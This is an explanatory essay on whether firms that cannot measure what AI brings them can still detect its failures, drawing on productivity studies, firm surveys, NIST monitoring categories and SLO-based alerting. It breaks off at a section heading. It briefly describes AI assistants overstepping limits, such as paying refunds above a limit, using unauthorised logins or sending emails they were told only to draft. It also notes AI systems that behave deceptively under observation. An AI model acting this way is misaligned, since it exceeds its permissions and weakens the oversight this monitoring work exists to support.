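# Whether firms that cannot measure AI benefits can detect AI failures

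## The question and the terms it needs

A firm that uses an artificial intelligence (AI) system needs to find out how the system changes the results the firm cares about, such as cost, revenue, quality or time. It also needs to find out when the system fails, which can mean that it stops responding, gives wrong answers, gets worse over months or does something nobody authorised. Many firms that use AI cannot say what they gain from it, which raises the suspicion that they cannot detect its failures either.

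The suspicion is plausible, but it combines separate claims about firms, methods and remedies, and evidence for one does not necessarily support the others.

### Firms, inputs and repair

On one reading, the question is whether firms that measure AI benefits badly also detect AI failures badly. This is a question about correlation, so answering it takes data on both practices in the same firms. One survey that finds poor benefit measurement and another that finds poor monitoring would not be enough, because the firms that measure benefits badly could be monitoring well. Even a strong correlation could have a common cause, such as a small budget or a shortage of skilled staff.

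The question can also be whether measuring benefits and detecting failures require the same inputs. Much of this can be worked out on paper by listing the records each task requires. An alarm that rings when a server stops needs no information about what the firm used to spend on the work, but a count of wrong decisions could serve both tasks.

The question of repair is whether a firm that improved its benefit measurement would also get better at noticing failures, or the other way round. A board deciding how to spend money would most like to know this, but neither the correlation nor the list of inputs settles it. If a small budget causes both weaknesses, a firm can fix one without improving the other. Even when two departments rely on the same log file, finance may open it only once a quarter, which is too late to catch a failure within days.

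The word "cannot" also covers two different situations, which *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) separates. The paper defines a detectability value, δ, which is 1 if at least one installed measurement moves outside its normal range while the system is failing, and 0 if none does. When δ = 0, the operator is blind to the failure. The blindness is incidental if an uninstalled measurement, built on signals the system already offers, would have caught the failure. It is structural if no measurement built on those signals could distinguish the failing system from a healthy one. More monitoring fixes incidental blindness, but structural blindness requires a different kind of information, such as people's own assessments of the answers.

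Firms that have not measured AI's benefits similarly differ in how fully they still could. A firm may have years of cost records that nobody has analysed, or it may have replaced the old way of working without recording anything about it, so later analysis can only partly recover the missing figures.

### A refund desk and a writing assistant

Two invented examples illustrate these distinctions. In the main one, a retailer uses an AI assistant to decide 10,000 refund requests a day. The assistant reads the customer's message, looks up the order, applies the refund policy, and pays or refuses. It gets 2% of decisions wrong, or 200 a day. Staff can check 200 decisions a day.

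The retailer gains nothing from the two figures being equal, because nobody knows in advance which 200 decisions are wrong. If staff pick cases at random, they check 2% of the requests and find, on average, 2% of the errors, which means they catch four a day and miss 196. The retailer also doesn't know at the start that the error rate is 2%, and has to estimate it from checks like these.

The assistant can refuse a valid claim or pay an invalid one, and customers have reason to complain only about the refusal. The assistant also makes payments itself, so it can do harm before any person has looked at a case.

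The contrasting case is a writing assistant that 400 office staff use to draft emails, summaries and reports. Someone normally reads a draft before it is used, so a single bad output is less dangerous. But the tool produces no list of decisions for a checker to work through, and many drafts have no single correct version. The gains are minutes saved here and there across 400 people. When a user corrects an error, usually no record of it remains.

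### Terms for measuring benefits

*Outcome measurement* means finding out how an AI system changed results the firm cares about. The retailer measures an outcome when it works out how much the assistant reduces its spending on each request. The main difficulty is separating the assistant's effect from other causes, since costs may also fall when the retailer changes its delivery company or sells fewer fragile goods.

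To separate the assistant's effect from such changes, the retailer can use a baseline, a comparison group or both. A *baseline* is a record of how the work went before the AI system, or before a change to it. For the refund desk, it could be the cost per request, waiting time and complaint rate from last year, when staff made all the decisions. In *Rules of Machine Learning*, a guide to engineering practice at Google, Zinkevich advises teams to track as much as possible in the current system before they decide what the machine learning will do. A *comparison group* is a set of similar cases or staff without the AI system, used to estimate what would have happened without it. The retailer would have one if it kept sending a random tenth of its requests to staff.

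The UK government's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions*, updated in July 2025, includes an invented case similar to the refund desk. A department gives some of its grant officers an AI tool that flags possible fraud, and the other officers work without it. Each group assesses about 20,000 applications. The officers with the tool reject 10% and the others 5%, a difference of 1,000 applications. Because it has a comparison group, the department knows how the tool affected the number of rejections, but not yet whether the additional rejections were correct.

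It would need *ground truth* for that, meaning the correct answer or real result against which someone can check an AI output. Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* defines it as "The thing that actually happened", and gives the example of a model that predicts whether a first-year student will graduate within six years. For a refund request, ground truth might be whether the parcel really arrived broken. In the grant case, the department uses successful appeals as an indirect sign of wrong rejections and finds no difference between the two groups. This is somewhat reassuring, but the measure misses wrongly rejected applicants who don't appeal.

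Firms have two common ways to judge outputs when they have no known answer to compare them with. In a *sampled review*, people check a random share of cases to estimate how often the system is wrong, as the retailer's staff do with their 200 a day. A *grader model* is an AI model that judges the outputs of another AI system. The retailer could use one to check all 10,000 decisions and mark those that seem to conflict with the policy. A grader model can cover far more cases than people can, but its verdicts are also AI outputs and may be wrong.

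### Terms for noticing failures

*Telemetry* is the data a running system produces about its own operation. The refund assistant's telemetry might include the number of requests per minute and the share that end in a technical error. The *Observability primer* from OpenTelemetry, a widely used open-source project for collecting such data, lists three forms. Metrics are numbers added up over a period of time, logs are time-stamped messages, and traces follow single requests. A *trace* for an AI system is the linked record of every step in handling one request, including calls to models and tools. For one refund, it would show the customer's message, the order lookup, the model's decision and the payment.

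A system's telemetry can look healthy while the system does its job badly. OpenTelemetry's example is a web shop that is up 100% of the time but does not always add black shoes to the basket when a customer clicks on them.

A *silent failure* sets off no alert, and people find it only through review, audit, complaint or harm. If the refund assistant promptly and politely refuses every claim for one brand of kettle, nothing may happen until customers write in. Researchers draw the line in somewhat different places:

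- Pandey and Singh (2026), in *FailureAtlas*, call a failure silent if the server returns the web's standard code for success and passes every standard health check while the content is wrong. "Loud" failures produce error codes, crashes or alarms.
- Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, describes a silent phase, in which a system is failing or has failed while all automated indicators stay green.
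- Bajaj looks at how a failure comes to light. Detection is immediate if an alert fires within minutes and delayed if it takes hours to days. A silent failure surfaces only through an audit, a user complaint or manual review, weeks to months later.

Under the definition used here, whether a failure is silent depends as much on the firm's alarms as on the failure itself. The kettle error is silent at a retailer that monitors only server errors, but it may trigger an alarm at one that tracks refusals by product. The user may still receive output when a failure is silent. In a personal-assistant system that Wu operates, a logging bug saved an error page instead of source material. A language model turned the error text into a fluent but invented report on a "platform crisis" at Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, and the system sent it to the user as a routine digest.

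*Time to detection* is the time between the start of a failure and the moment someone responsible learns of it. If a faulty policy update goes live on Monday morning and the head of customer service hears of it on Thursday morning, the time to detection is three days. *Reducing MTTD for High-Severity Incidents* (Bütow, Kehoe and colleagues, 2018), a guide by engineers who run large online services, instead defines the endpoint as the moment the incident reaches a technical lead on call who can start work on it. That endpoint suits an outage better than a run of bad refund decisions, where the person who needs to know may not be an engineer. An average of detection times covers only the failures that somebody eventually found, so a firm with a short average may detect failures quickly or may not have discovered its slow cases.

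### Four classes of failure

*Outages and technical errors* stop the system or make it return an error instead of a result. *Wrong answers* are outputs that look normal but are incorrect. *Drift* is a gradual or unannounced change in the inputs, the model, or the relation between inputs and correct answers. *Misbehaviour* is an AI system acting against its instructions, its permissions or the firm's rules, whether or not it completes the task.

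Drift often shows up as wrong answers, but detecting it requires a comparison over time. A firm can estimate a steady 2% error rate from one large enough sample, whereas it can see a rise from 2% to 4% only if it has an earlier figure. Zinkevich describes a data table in Google's app store that had gone six months without an update. The system kept working, and refreshing the table alone raised the rate at which people installed apps by 2%.

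Misbehaviour differs from the other kinds of failure because it can occur even when the result is correct. For example, an assistant might pay a valid refund using login details it had no permission to use.

Bajaj instead divides failures into six classes according to which part of the system breaks, so that each problem reaches the team responsible for it. One class is failure of the evaluation equipment itself. In the four-class scheme, a broken monitor counts as a reason why some other failure goes undetected.

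The most useful public scheme to set beside these classes comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In NIST AI 800-4, published in March 2026, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, sort monitoring into six categories, each with a guiding question:

- functionality: does the system continue to work as intended?
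- operational: is service consistent across the infrastructure?
- human factors: is the system transparent to people, and of high quality?
- security: is it secure against attacks and misuse?
- compliance: does it follow the relevant regulations and directives?
- large-scale impacts: does it promote human flourishing?

| Class of failure | At the refund desk | With the writing assistant | Closest NIST categories |
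|---|---|---|---|
| Outages and technical errors | Payment requests time out | Staff cannot open the tool | Operational |
| Wrong answers | The assistant refuses a valid claim | A summary contains a false figure | Functionality, human factors |
| Drift | Errors rise from 2% to 4% after a supplier updates the model | Summaries start to leave out more after an update | Functionality |
| Misbehaviour | The assistant pays out more than its limit allows | The assistant sends an email it had instructions only to draft | Compliance, security |

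The fit is loose in places, and Rao and colleagues note that their categories overlap. Wrong answers fall under two headings because the definition of human factors monitoring includes high-quality outputs. Misbehaviour is harder to place because the security category mainly concerns attack and misuse by people, although it also covers AI systems that behave deceptively under observation. An assistant that openly exceeds its payment limit fits better under compliance, which covers "controls" and "guidelines" as well as law. The large-scale impacts category has no counterpart among the four classes because it mostly concerns effects well beyond the deploying firm.

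CAISI built the scheme from papers and workshops. Its staff drafted categories from an initial 23 papers and also had three language models propose categories from the abstracts. Three virtual workshops followed in April and May 2025, with 33 attendees from federal agencies, 26 invited outside experts and 157 people at a session of NIST's AI Consortium. These figures add up to 216, but the text elsewhere gives a total of over 250 participants, and the acknowledgements mention about 200 outside experts. Two reviewers sorted the workshop statements by theme, and the reading list grew to 87 papers, with a cutoff of June 2025.

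This makes NIST AI 800-4 a good guide to what informed practitioners found difficult in mid-2025. It is not a survey and does not estimate how many firms have a given problem. Rao and colleagues cover only the AI system and the components it directly interacts with, and leave out adoption and wider economic trends. None of their six guiding questions is about what the deploying firm gains, which is half of the question here. They come closest when they remark that operators seldom track indirect costs, such as human labour, beyond the cost of computing.

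## How firms measure what AI brings them

Firms estimate the benefit of an AI system in roughly five ways. From weakest to strongest, they measure how much people use it, ask users how much time it saves, compare results before and after adopting it, compare groups that get it earlier with groups that get it later, or assign cases to it at random. The stronger methods need a baseline, a comparison group or both.

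### Counting use and activity

Usage counts cost almost nothing, because the supplier of an AI tool normally records them for billing. They cover active users, requests and tokens, the small chunks of text by which suppliers charge. The firm with the writing assistant might learn that 320 of its 400 staff opened the tool last week. That would show that staff have adopted the tool, but not whether their reports became better or quicker to write. A tool that works badly can even increase usage, since someone who asks four times for a usable summary adds four requests to the total.

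Counts of finished work come closer to measuring results, but they need a stable unit. Shore (2026) argues in *Measuring AI's Impact on Delivery Speed* that software teams have none, because features vary in size, bugs vary in difficulty, and the points that teams assign to planned work are arbitrary. Shore also separates speed from productivity, which he defines as the value produced divided by the money spent.

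The measured benefit of AI can vary greatly with the unit of measurement. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store code and work on it together. They used Microsoft's internal data and public records to find out when each developer started using AI tools. They then matched each one with a similarly active developer from the same calendar week a year earlier, because many people who seem not to use AI today may be using it privately. The table gives their estimates for developers who adopted all three generations of tool: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

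| What was counted | Level after adoption, as a multiple of the level without AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved bundles of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (versions published for use) | 1.3 |

For the same developers, a firm would report a seventeenfold increase if it counted lines of code and a 30% increase if it counted releases.

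Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinkage to the work people still do in reviewing changes, combining them and deciding what to publish. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and the human effort that follows it. This elasticity measures how easily one input can replace another, and a value near zero means that both are needed in nearly fixed proportions. In a textbook production function with this elasticity and equal weight on the two inputs, doubling the code while human effort stays the same raises output by about 21%, and an unlimited supply of code raises it by only about 26%.

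Across four large app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose overall, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not increase in any marketplace. The study has limits for a firm that wants to apply it, because Demirer and colleagues could judge quality only indirectly, through ratings and downloads, and their data leave out software that firms build for themselves.

### Asking users how much time they save

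Self-reports need only a questionnaire, and they can cover work that leaves no log, such as drafting an awkward email. But users have to imagine how long the same work would have taken without AI.

METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 (METR, 2026). The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. When METR asked about the value of the work, the median respondent reported that AI made it 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the question's wording. Gains in speed and value can differ because AI changes which tasks people take on. For example, a researcher may use AI to quickly build an interactive dashboard that would once have taken days, but this adds little value if the project barely needed it.

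Even the lower figures may be too high. In a trial METR ran in early 2025, developers overestimated AI's effect on their task times by 40 percentage points on average. An error of that size could make a 20% slowdown feel like a 20% speed-up. Seven survey respondents reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more measures of value. METR could inspect public output from two of them and concluded that both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial, though they may have overcorrected.

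If the firm with the writing assistant surveys all 400 users instead of 50, it gets a more precise average of what they believe, but any bias they share remains. METR still recommends surveys as cheap supplementary evidence, and suggests asking managers or productivity researchers about value rather than individual staff about speed.

### Comparing before and after

A before-and-after comparison needs a baseline measurement, repeated once the AI system is running. *How Should We Measure AI?*, a 2026 blog essay, illustrates why the baseline matters with employees who complete a process in 20 minutes using an AI assistant. The assistant helped if the process used to take 30 minutes and made things worse if it used to take 18. If it used to take 30 but the error rate has since doubled, the firm cannot say whether the time saved is worth the extra errors.

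Even with a baseline, a firm can mistake the effects of other changes for the effects of AI. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months. Between early 2025 and April 2026, the monthly average per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3 pull requests, or 2.09 times the baseline. Changes in staff do not explain the rise, since the 246 developers active in both periods increased their output by slightly more. But the comparison can't separate the effect of AI from that of everything else that happened over the year, including the pressure of the target itself.

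Counting pull requests also leaves out the cost of the tools. Spending on the company's main AI coding tool rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026. Pull requests per developer rose to about 1.7 times their earlier level over the same months, so the tool cost per pull request increased more than tenfold.

### Introducing the system in stages

In a staggered rollout, a firm gives the AI system to different groups at different times and compares the groups that have it with those still waiting. For each person or team, the firm records monthly output and the date they started using the system. Suppose a firm's Leeds office produces 30% more reports after it gets a writing assistant, while its Cardiff office, still waiting, produces 10% more over the same months. The estimated effect is the difference of 20 percentage points. Economists call this method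 difference-in-differences.

He and colleagues applied it to 28 months of records covering 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests. The model behind their main estimate has this form:

log(y_it) = α_i + γ_t + β₁ · Adopted_it + β₂ · log(1 + CumAI_i,t−1) + ε_it

Here y_it is the number of pull requests that developer i wrote in month t. The term α_i gives each developer a separate starting level, so the model compares each developer with themselves. The term γ_t does the same for each month, which removes anything that affected everyone at once, such as a holiday. Adopted_it is 1 in months when the developer used AI and 0 otherwise. CumAI is the total number of AI-written lines the developer had accumulated by the previous month, and ε_it is the remaining variation.

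Starting to use AI raised the number of pull requests by about 12%, or 0.11 on the logarithmic scale. At the level of use in April 2026, accumulated experience brought the total to 0.38, or 1.46 times as many pull requests. The before-and-after figure was 2.09. The difference comes from increases that reached all developers in the same months, and the data cannot show how much of that shared increase AI caused. If better models or automated code review helped everyone at once, the monthly terms remove that benefit along with the effect of holidays. He and colleagues therefore estimate that AI multiplied the company's output by between about 1.5 and 2.09.

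The method assumes that, without AI, both groups would have followed the same trend. At this company, developers chose when to start, and the early adopters already produced far more than their colleagues. He and colleagues found no steady rise in output before adoption, which supports the assumption, but a developer who adopted AI and began working harder in the same month would still distort the result. Estimates of the average increase in output at adoption ranged from about 14% to 42% depending on the statistical method, and the two lowest were not significant at the usual 5% level. The comparison group also shrinks as more developers adopt AI, and after the last model release in the study, only 36 developers were working without it.

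A firm can prevent self-selection by randomly choosing the order in which teams get the system. McKinsey's *From promise to impact* advises firms to design the deployment from the start with either a staggered rollout or an A/B test, which splits users or cases between two versions.

He and colleagues used the same records to look for damage as well as output. They tracked reverts, which are changes that undo earlier ones. The share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly across the company, and it did not rise for individual developers after they adopted AI. Developers were also no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after an AI-written change.

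Code review changed much more. The number of pull requests grew 3.1 times while the number of reviewers grew 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled. The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. A revert requires somebody to find the fault, and people were examining less of the code. The flat revert rate is therefore good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but weaker evidence that quality held up. He and colleagues also warn that the revert rate doesn't capture incidents or code that becomes hard to maintain.

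### Assigning cases at random

Random assignment solves the problem that people who choose to use AI may differ from those who don't. The firm randomly picks which cases, tasks or people get the system, so any other differences between the groups are due to chance. It records the assignment and the result for every case, including those that went wrong or were never finished.

METR's trial in early 2025 used this method with experienced open-source developers. The developers listed tasks they intended to do, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The result is weak evidence about the tools of late 2026, but it matters here because the same developers believed that AI had made them faster.

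The follow-up shows how a randomized trial can become unreliable. In August 2025, METR (2026) started a new experiment with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. With AI, tasks took an estimated 18% less time for the returning developers (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less for the new ones (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, and METR thinks the true speed-up is probably larger.

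Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part in the study, although a pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour probably contributed. Between 30% and 50% of those who took part held back tasks they did not want to do without AI, probably the ones on which AI would have helped most. One developer finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. Time records also became unreliable because developers worked on other things while an AI agent was running.

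Randomising by person instead of by task would stop developers from holding back particular tasks. But METR expects that it would deter more developers from taking part, and it makes a real effect harder to detect. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes another approach. Every participant in this pilot used AI, randomly assigned as either Anthropic's Opus 4.6 or its newer Fable 5, and had eight hours to make the same program run faster. Participants with Fable 5 reached the Opus 4.6 group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

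A firm whose staff refuse to give up AI can use this design to find out whether an upgrade is worth its price, but not to find out what the firm gains from having AI at all.

### How many cases a trial needs

Random assignment works at the refund desk but is harder to use with the writing assistant, mainly because of sample size. A trial compares the averages of two groups, and these averages differ a little by chance even if the AI system has no effect. The more individual results vary, the larger the groups must be to distinguish a real effect from chance.

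A standard rule of thumb gives the number of cases needed in each group:

n = 16 × variance / effect²

The variance is the square of the standard deviation, which describes how far individual results typically lie from the average. The 16 follows from accepting, by convention, a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no effect and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. Together these require the effect to be about 2.8 times the standard error of the difference between the groups. With n cases in each group, that standard error is the standard deviation multiplied by √(2/n). Solving for n gives a factor of 15.7, which people round to 16.

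Suppose the cost of handling a refund request has a standard deviation of £20, and the retailer wants to detect a saving of £0.50 per request. It needs 16 × 400 / 0.25 = 25,600 requests in each group. With 10,000 requests a day split evenly between the assistant and staff, this takes about five days. The saving is tiny compared with the variation between requests, but it adds up to about £1.8 million a year.

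Detecting a saving of £0.25 would take four times as many requests, or about 20 days. If the retailer could spare staff for only a tenth of requests, the original trial would take about 14 days, because the smaller group limits the precision. The retailer also has to keep following cases after it stops assigning them, because some costs arrive late. For example, if a customer appeals three weeks after a refusal, the cost of that appeal would not appear in a five-day count.

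For the writing assistant, suppose that output per person has a standard deviation of 30% of the average and that the tool raises output by 5%. The firm then needs 16 × 900 / 25 = 576 people in each group, but it has only 400 users, or 200 per group. A 5% gain across 400 people is equivalent to 20 additional staff, which is well worth having, but a trial of this size has only about a 38% chance of detecting it. The estimate would have to reach almost 6% to be statistically significant, so a trial that detected the gain would overstate it.

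This trial needs fewer people if the firm has a record of each person's output from before the tool arrived, because it can then adjust for some people always producing more than others. When earlier and later output have a correlation of 0.8, the adjustment cuts the required number by 64%, from 576 to about 207 per group, which leaves the firm only slightly short. The firm must still use its own judgment to decide what to count as output for people who write emails, summaries and reports of very different kinds.

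### What surveys of firms can show

A firm that reports no benefit from AI may be in one of three situations:

- *No return:* the firm used a method that could have detected a worthwhile gain, and found none.
- *Return not measured:* the firm still could measure it, but nobody has done the work.
- *Return cannot be measured:* the firm lacks a baseline, a comparison group or enough cases for the effect it is looking for.

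Surveys often group respondents who see no benefit from AI with those who do not know whether there is one. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,719 people in 97 countries, conducted for the consultancy McKinsey in May and June 2026. In it, 37% of respondents attributed at least some of their organisation's earnings before interest and taxes to AI, about the same share as a year earlier. The other 63% can include respondents who do not know, so the result does not show that AI brings nothing to their organisations. Among respondents who used AI in their own jobs, 80% said it had improved their productivity.

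The report's cost charts have a similar problem. In supply chain management, where savings were most common, 41% of respondents at organisations using AI for that work reported lower costs. The chart omits everyone who answered "cost increase", "no change", "not applicable" or "don't know", so readers can't tell how the remaining 59% split among those answers. Tinkoff and colleagues do show "don't know" separately in their charts on staff numbers.

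*Firm Data on AI*, a February 2026 working paper by Yotzov, Barrero, Bloom, Davis and colleagues, has a larger sample. According to the summary in *How Should We Measure AI?*, the researchers surveyed almost 6,000 senior executives in Australia, Germany, Britain and the United States over the winter of 2025–26. Some 69% of firms used AI, but about nine in ten executives reported that it had no impact on employment or productivity over the previous three years. "No impact" may be less definite than it sounds. An executive could give that answer after a careful study, or because no change was visible in the accounts, where a gain of 1% or 2% would be hard to see.

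Forrester's *Three Questions That Will Define AI In 2026* reports that only 13% of firms say AI has improved their earnings before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortisation, and that fewer than a third link AI's contributions to profit and loss. If most firms do not make that link, the 13% figure is weak evidence that AI does not raise earnings.

Gartner (2026) asked more directly about measurement in a survey of 1,303 respondents at organisations with annual revenue of at least $50 million, conducted between January and April 2026. Roughly 11% of organisations did not know what their function had spent on AI in 2025, so they could not calculate a return. Companies that Gartner classes as low performers did not know the return on 29% of their AI initiatives, while high performers reported positive returns on 81% of theirs. But Gartner's definition of a high performer includes constant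 tracking of returns, so the comparison cannot show that tracking leads to better returns.

*Enterprises report AI maturity but struggle to show ROI* (Sugue, 2026) describes a survey of 500 technical decision-makers by the data management company Komprise. Some 68% called their organisation maturing or mature in AI. The survey covered five areas, and an average of 28% had quantified a return in each, ranging from 21% for operational savings to 38% for customer service. At least 38% of organisations must therefore have quantified a return somewhere, so the 28% average understates the share that have measured any return.

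*How Should We Measure AI?* also summarises a survey of 600 senior executives by the software company Veeam, in which 85% reported significant success from their data initiatives and 45% had never formally measured the return. Those shares add up to 130%, so at least 30% must have reported success without formally measuring the return. The question concerned data initiatives in general, not only AI. Komprise and Veeam both sell data management products, which gives them an interest in finding problems with data management.

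Executives in some surveys are fairly confident about the return on AI. In a survey of 1,200 chief executives from August and September 2026 (Neely, 2026, *EY-Parthenon CEO Outlook*), only 16% could see AI costs in detail and in real time and were highly confident in the return, but another 56% could reliably see most costs and were reasonably confident. Knowledge at Wharton reports on a 2025 survey of more than 800 senior leaders at large American companies, who were starting to see financial gains. Both surveys record confidence, and the Veeam figures are a reason not to treat that as measurement.

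Together, the surveys support the claim that many firms have not measured their return on AI. They are much weaker evidence of how many firms get no return, and none of their figures shows how many firms could no longer measure their return if they tried.

### The inputs that firms lack

*From promise to impact* calls the impact of AI "fully measurable". That is a fair description of the refund desk, but too optimistic for the writing assistant unless the firm planned ahead. The two cases differ in the number of observations and in whether the firm has four inputs.

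The *baseline* is the easiest to lose. Without one, the retailer could still send a random share of requests to staff, or compare one version of the assistant with the next. *How Should We Measure AI?* therefore goes too far when it argues that an organisation that deploys a system without a baseline can no longer evaluate it. But staff who have not decided a refund for a year will probably be slower than they used to be, so the assistant will look better against them than it would have at the start.

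METR's second trial showed that a *comparison group* becomes harder to keep as people come to rely on AI, so a firm does best to reserve one at launch, with a fixed end date. The cost can be small. If the assistant does save £0.50 per request, leaving 25,600 requests with staff costs the retailer £12,800 in lost savings, less than the assistant would save in three days of full use.

*Case-level records* contain one entry for each request, with the time, the handling cost, the decision, who or what made it, which version of the AI system was running, and any later correction. Many finance reports contain only monthly totals. The retailer could not calculate the £20 standard deviation from such totals, and a year would give it twelve observations instead of more than three million. The correction field also helps to find wrong decisions, as the reverts did in the study by He and colleagues.

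Finally, measurement needs named owners. McKinsey's *From promise to impact* divides AI metrics into five layers and assigns an owner to each. Finance owns financial impact, the business unit head owns strategic outcomes such as customer satisfaction, and a process owner handles operational results such as cost per case. Product and frontline leaders own adoption, while data science and engineering leaders own technical performance, including error rates and drift. McKinsey recommends combining all five in a shared "evidence pack" that managers review monthly and quarterly. At a retailer without such a review, finance could know the cost of a refund and engineers could know the error rate, with nobody responsible for combining the two.

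## What ordinary IT monitoring catches

An IT department can notice that its email server has stopped without knowing what email is worth to the firm. IT teams have long caught outages in systems whose value nobody had calculated. This is the best reason to doubt that a firm must measure the benefits of AI before it can detect AI failures. An outage alarm requires only one of the four inputs needed to measure benefits, a named owner, who receives the alert.

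Engineers who run large services also separate detecting failures from measuring benefits. Google's *Monitoring Distributed Systems*, a chapter on how the company monitors its own services, mentions business analytics only as another possible use of monitoring data.

### From signal to repair

A monitor tracks a signal from the running system, such as the share of requests that fail, and alerts an on-call engineer if the signal crosses a threshold. The engineer diagnoses and fixes the cause, or restores the service in a quicker way and fixes the cause later.

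*An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) reproduces an alert from Microsoft that shows these steps. The monitor counted failed calls from one service to others, with a threshold of 4% over the past 60 minutes. Its alert named the affected service, listed the failures by type and linked to a troubleshooting guide. The list included six login failures with a note that the application's secret keys had expired. Chen and colleagues identify the expired keys as the root cause, so the engineer could find it by reading the alert.

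Engineers' attention is the scarcest resource in this process. Google's *On-Call* sets a target of at most two incidents per shift, so that engineers have time to follow up on each one. When alerts come too often, people skim or ignore them, including the real ones. For example, the team that ran Bigtable, a Google storage service, spent so much time sorting through alerts that it often missed the problems affecting users. The team temporarily loosened its performance target and switched off email alerts, which gave it time to fix the underlying faults.

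*X-lifecycle Learning for Cloud Incident Management using LLMs* (2024) reports that cloud developers create monitors through trial and error and "tribal knowledge". This can produce bad alert thresholds, but knowing the system's financial return would do little to improve them.

### The four standard signals

Google advises teams that can measure only four things about a service to choose these:

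- *Latency* is the time it takes to serve a request. Averages can mislead, because a service with an average of a tenth of a second may still take five seconds for 1% of requests.
- *Traffic* is the demand on the system, such as refund requests per hour. If it falls to zero at midday, customers probably can't reach the refund form, even if no server reports an error.
- *Errors* are requests that fail. A team can also count a request as failed if it takes longer than the firm has promised.
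- *Saturation* is how full the system is. If the retailer rents its AI model, the tightest limit may be the supplier's cap on requests per minute.

Traffic does need a comparison with the past, but last week's traffic is enough, and the system records that anyway.

Google also counts responses with the wrong content as errors, and notes that only end-to-end tests of the system can detect them.

### An alert rule for the refund assistant

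An alert rule usually starts from a service-level target, the share of requests that should succeed over a period. Suppose the retailer chooses 99.9% over 30 days. The assistant handles 300,000 requests in that time, so 300 may fail. Engineers call this allowance the error budget, and the burn rate shows how fast the system is using it up:

burn rate = actual error rate / error rate the target allows

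At a burn rate of 1, the budget lasts 30 days. Google's *Alerting on SLOs* recommends alerting an engineer immediately when a service uses 2% of its budget within an hour. Since 30 days contain 720 hours, this is a burn rate of 0.02 × 720 = 14.4. For the retailer, that burn rate means an error rate of 1.44%, or about six failures in an average hour of 417 requests.

The rule also requires the burn rate over the past five minutes to exceed 14.4. Without this condition, the alert could keep firing for almost an hour after a repair, because the hourly figure would still include the earlier failures.

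Slower rules catch smaller problems. Google recommends an immediate alert at a burn rate of 6 over six hours. For a burn rate of 3 over one day or 1 over three days, it recommends a ticket, which can wait until the next working day. If traffic is steady and there were no earlier failures, the time until a rule fires is its window length times the threshold error rate, divided by the actual error rate.

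| Share of requests that fail | First rule to fire | Time until it fires | Failed requests by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 hour, immediate alert | 52 seconds | 6 |
| 5% | 1 hour, immediate alert | 17 minutes | 6 |
| 1% | 6 hours, immediate alert | 3 hours 36 minutes | 15 |
| 0.2% | 3 days, ticket | 36 hours | 30 |

None of these figures came from the finance department. Someone had to choose 99.9% over 99%, but Google treats that as a product decision. It depends on how much failure customers will tolerate, so the retailer can make it without knowing whether the assistant saves money.

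The same rule would not alert the retailer to the assistant's wrong decisions, because the system returns a wrong refusal with the same success code as a correct one. The assistant gets 2% of its decisions wrong. If those counted as errors, the burn rate would be 20, an engineer would get an alert after 43 minutes, and the month's budget would be gone in a day and a half. Google's method could count them, since it accepts any ratio of bad events to all events, but the retailer has no way to mark a decision as wrong soon after the assistant makes it, which would require checking the answers themselves.

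Some misbehaviour is easier to count as an error. If the payment system rejects every refund above the assistant's limit, an attempt to exceed the limit shows up as a failed request.

### Scheduled test requests

The retailer can send its own requests instead of waiting for customers. Every minute, a script could submit a claim for a broken kettle on a dummy order and check that the assistant approves exactly £20 within ten seconds. The retailer knows the right answer in advance, so the test can catch a wrong decision as well as a timeout. Google says that checking more than once or twice a minute is probably unnecessary for a service that aims to be up 99.9% of the time.

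Test requests also help prevent needless alerts when there is little real traffic. At four in the morning, the refund desk might receive 30 requests an hour, so a single failure produces an error rate of 3.3%, enough to wake an engineer. Adding 60 successful tests an hour to the count lowers the rate to 1.1%, which is too low to trigger the alert.

During the day, mixing test requests with customers' requests can also hide a real problem. If 1.5% of customers' requests fail in an average hour, adding 60 successful tests lowers the measured failure rate to 1.3%, just below the threshold. Google warns that successful test requests can hide failures that affect only real users. The retailer can reduce this risk by also tracking the two kinds of request separately.

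A bigger limitation is that the tests cover only the cases somebody thought of. A daily run of 1,440 broken-kettle claims does not test late parcels or claims written in Polish. Adding more tests helps only up to a point. The personal-assistant system that Wu operates had 4,286 tests and 827 governance checks, and all of them passed during most of the silent failures in the study. Wu points out that this is partly because the study collected failures that the tests had missed.

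If a supplier hosts the writing assistant, only the supplier's engineers see the server data, so a scheduled test may be the only technical signal the firm controls. The firm can request a summary of the same paragraph every few minutes and check that one arrives, though it is harder to check automatically that the summary is good.

### Where the chain weakens for generative AI

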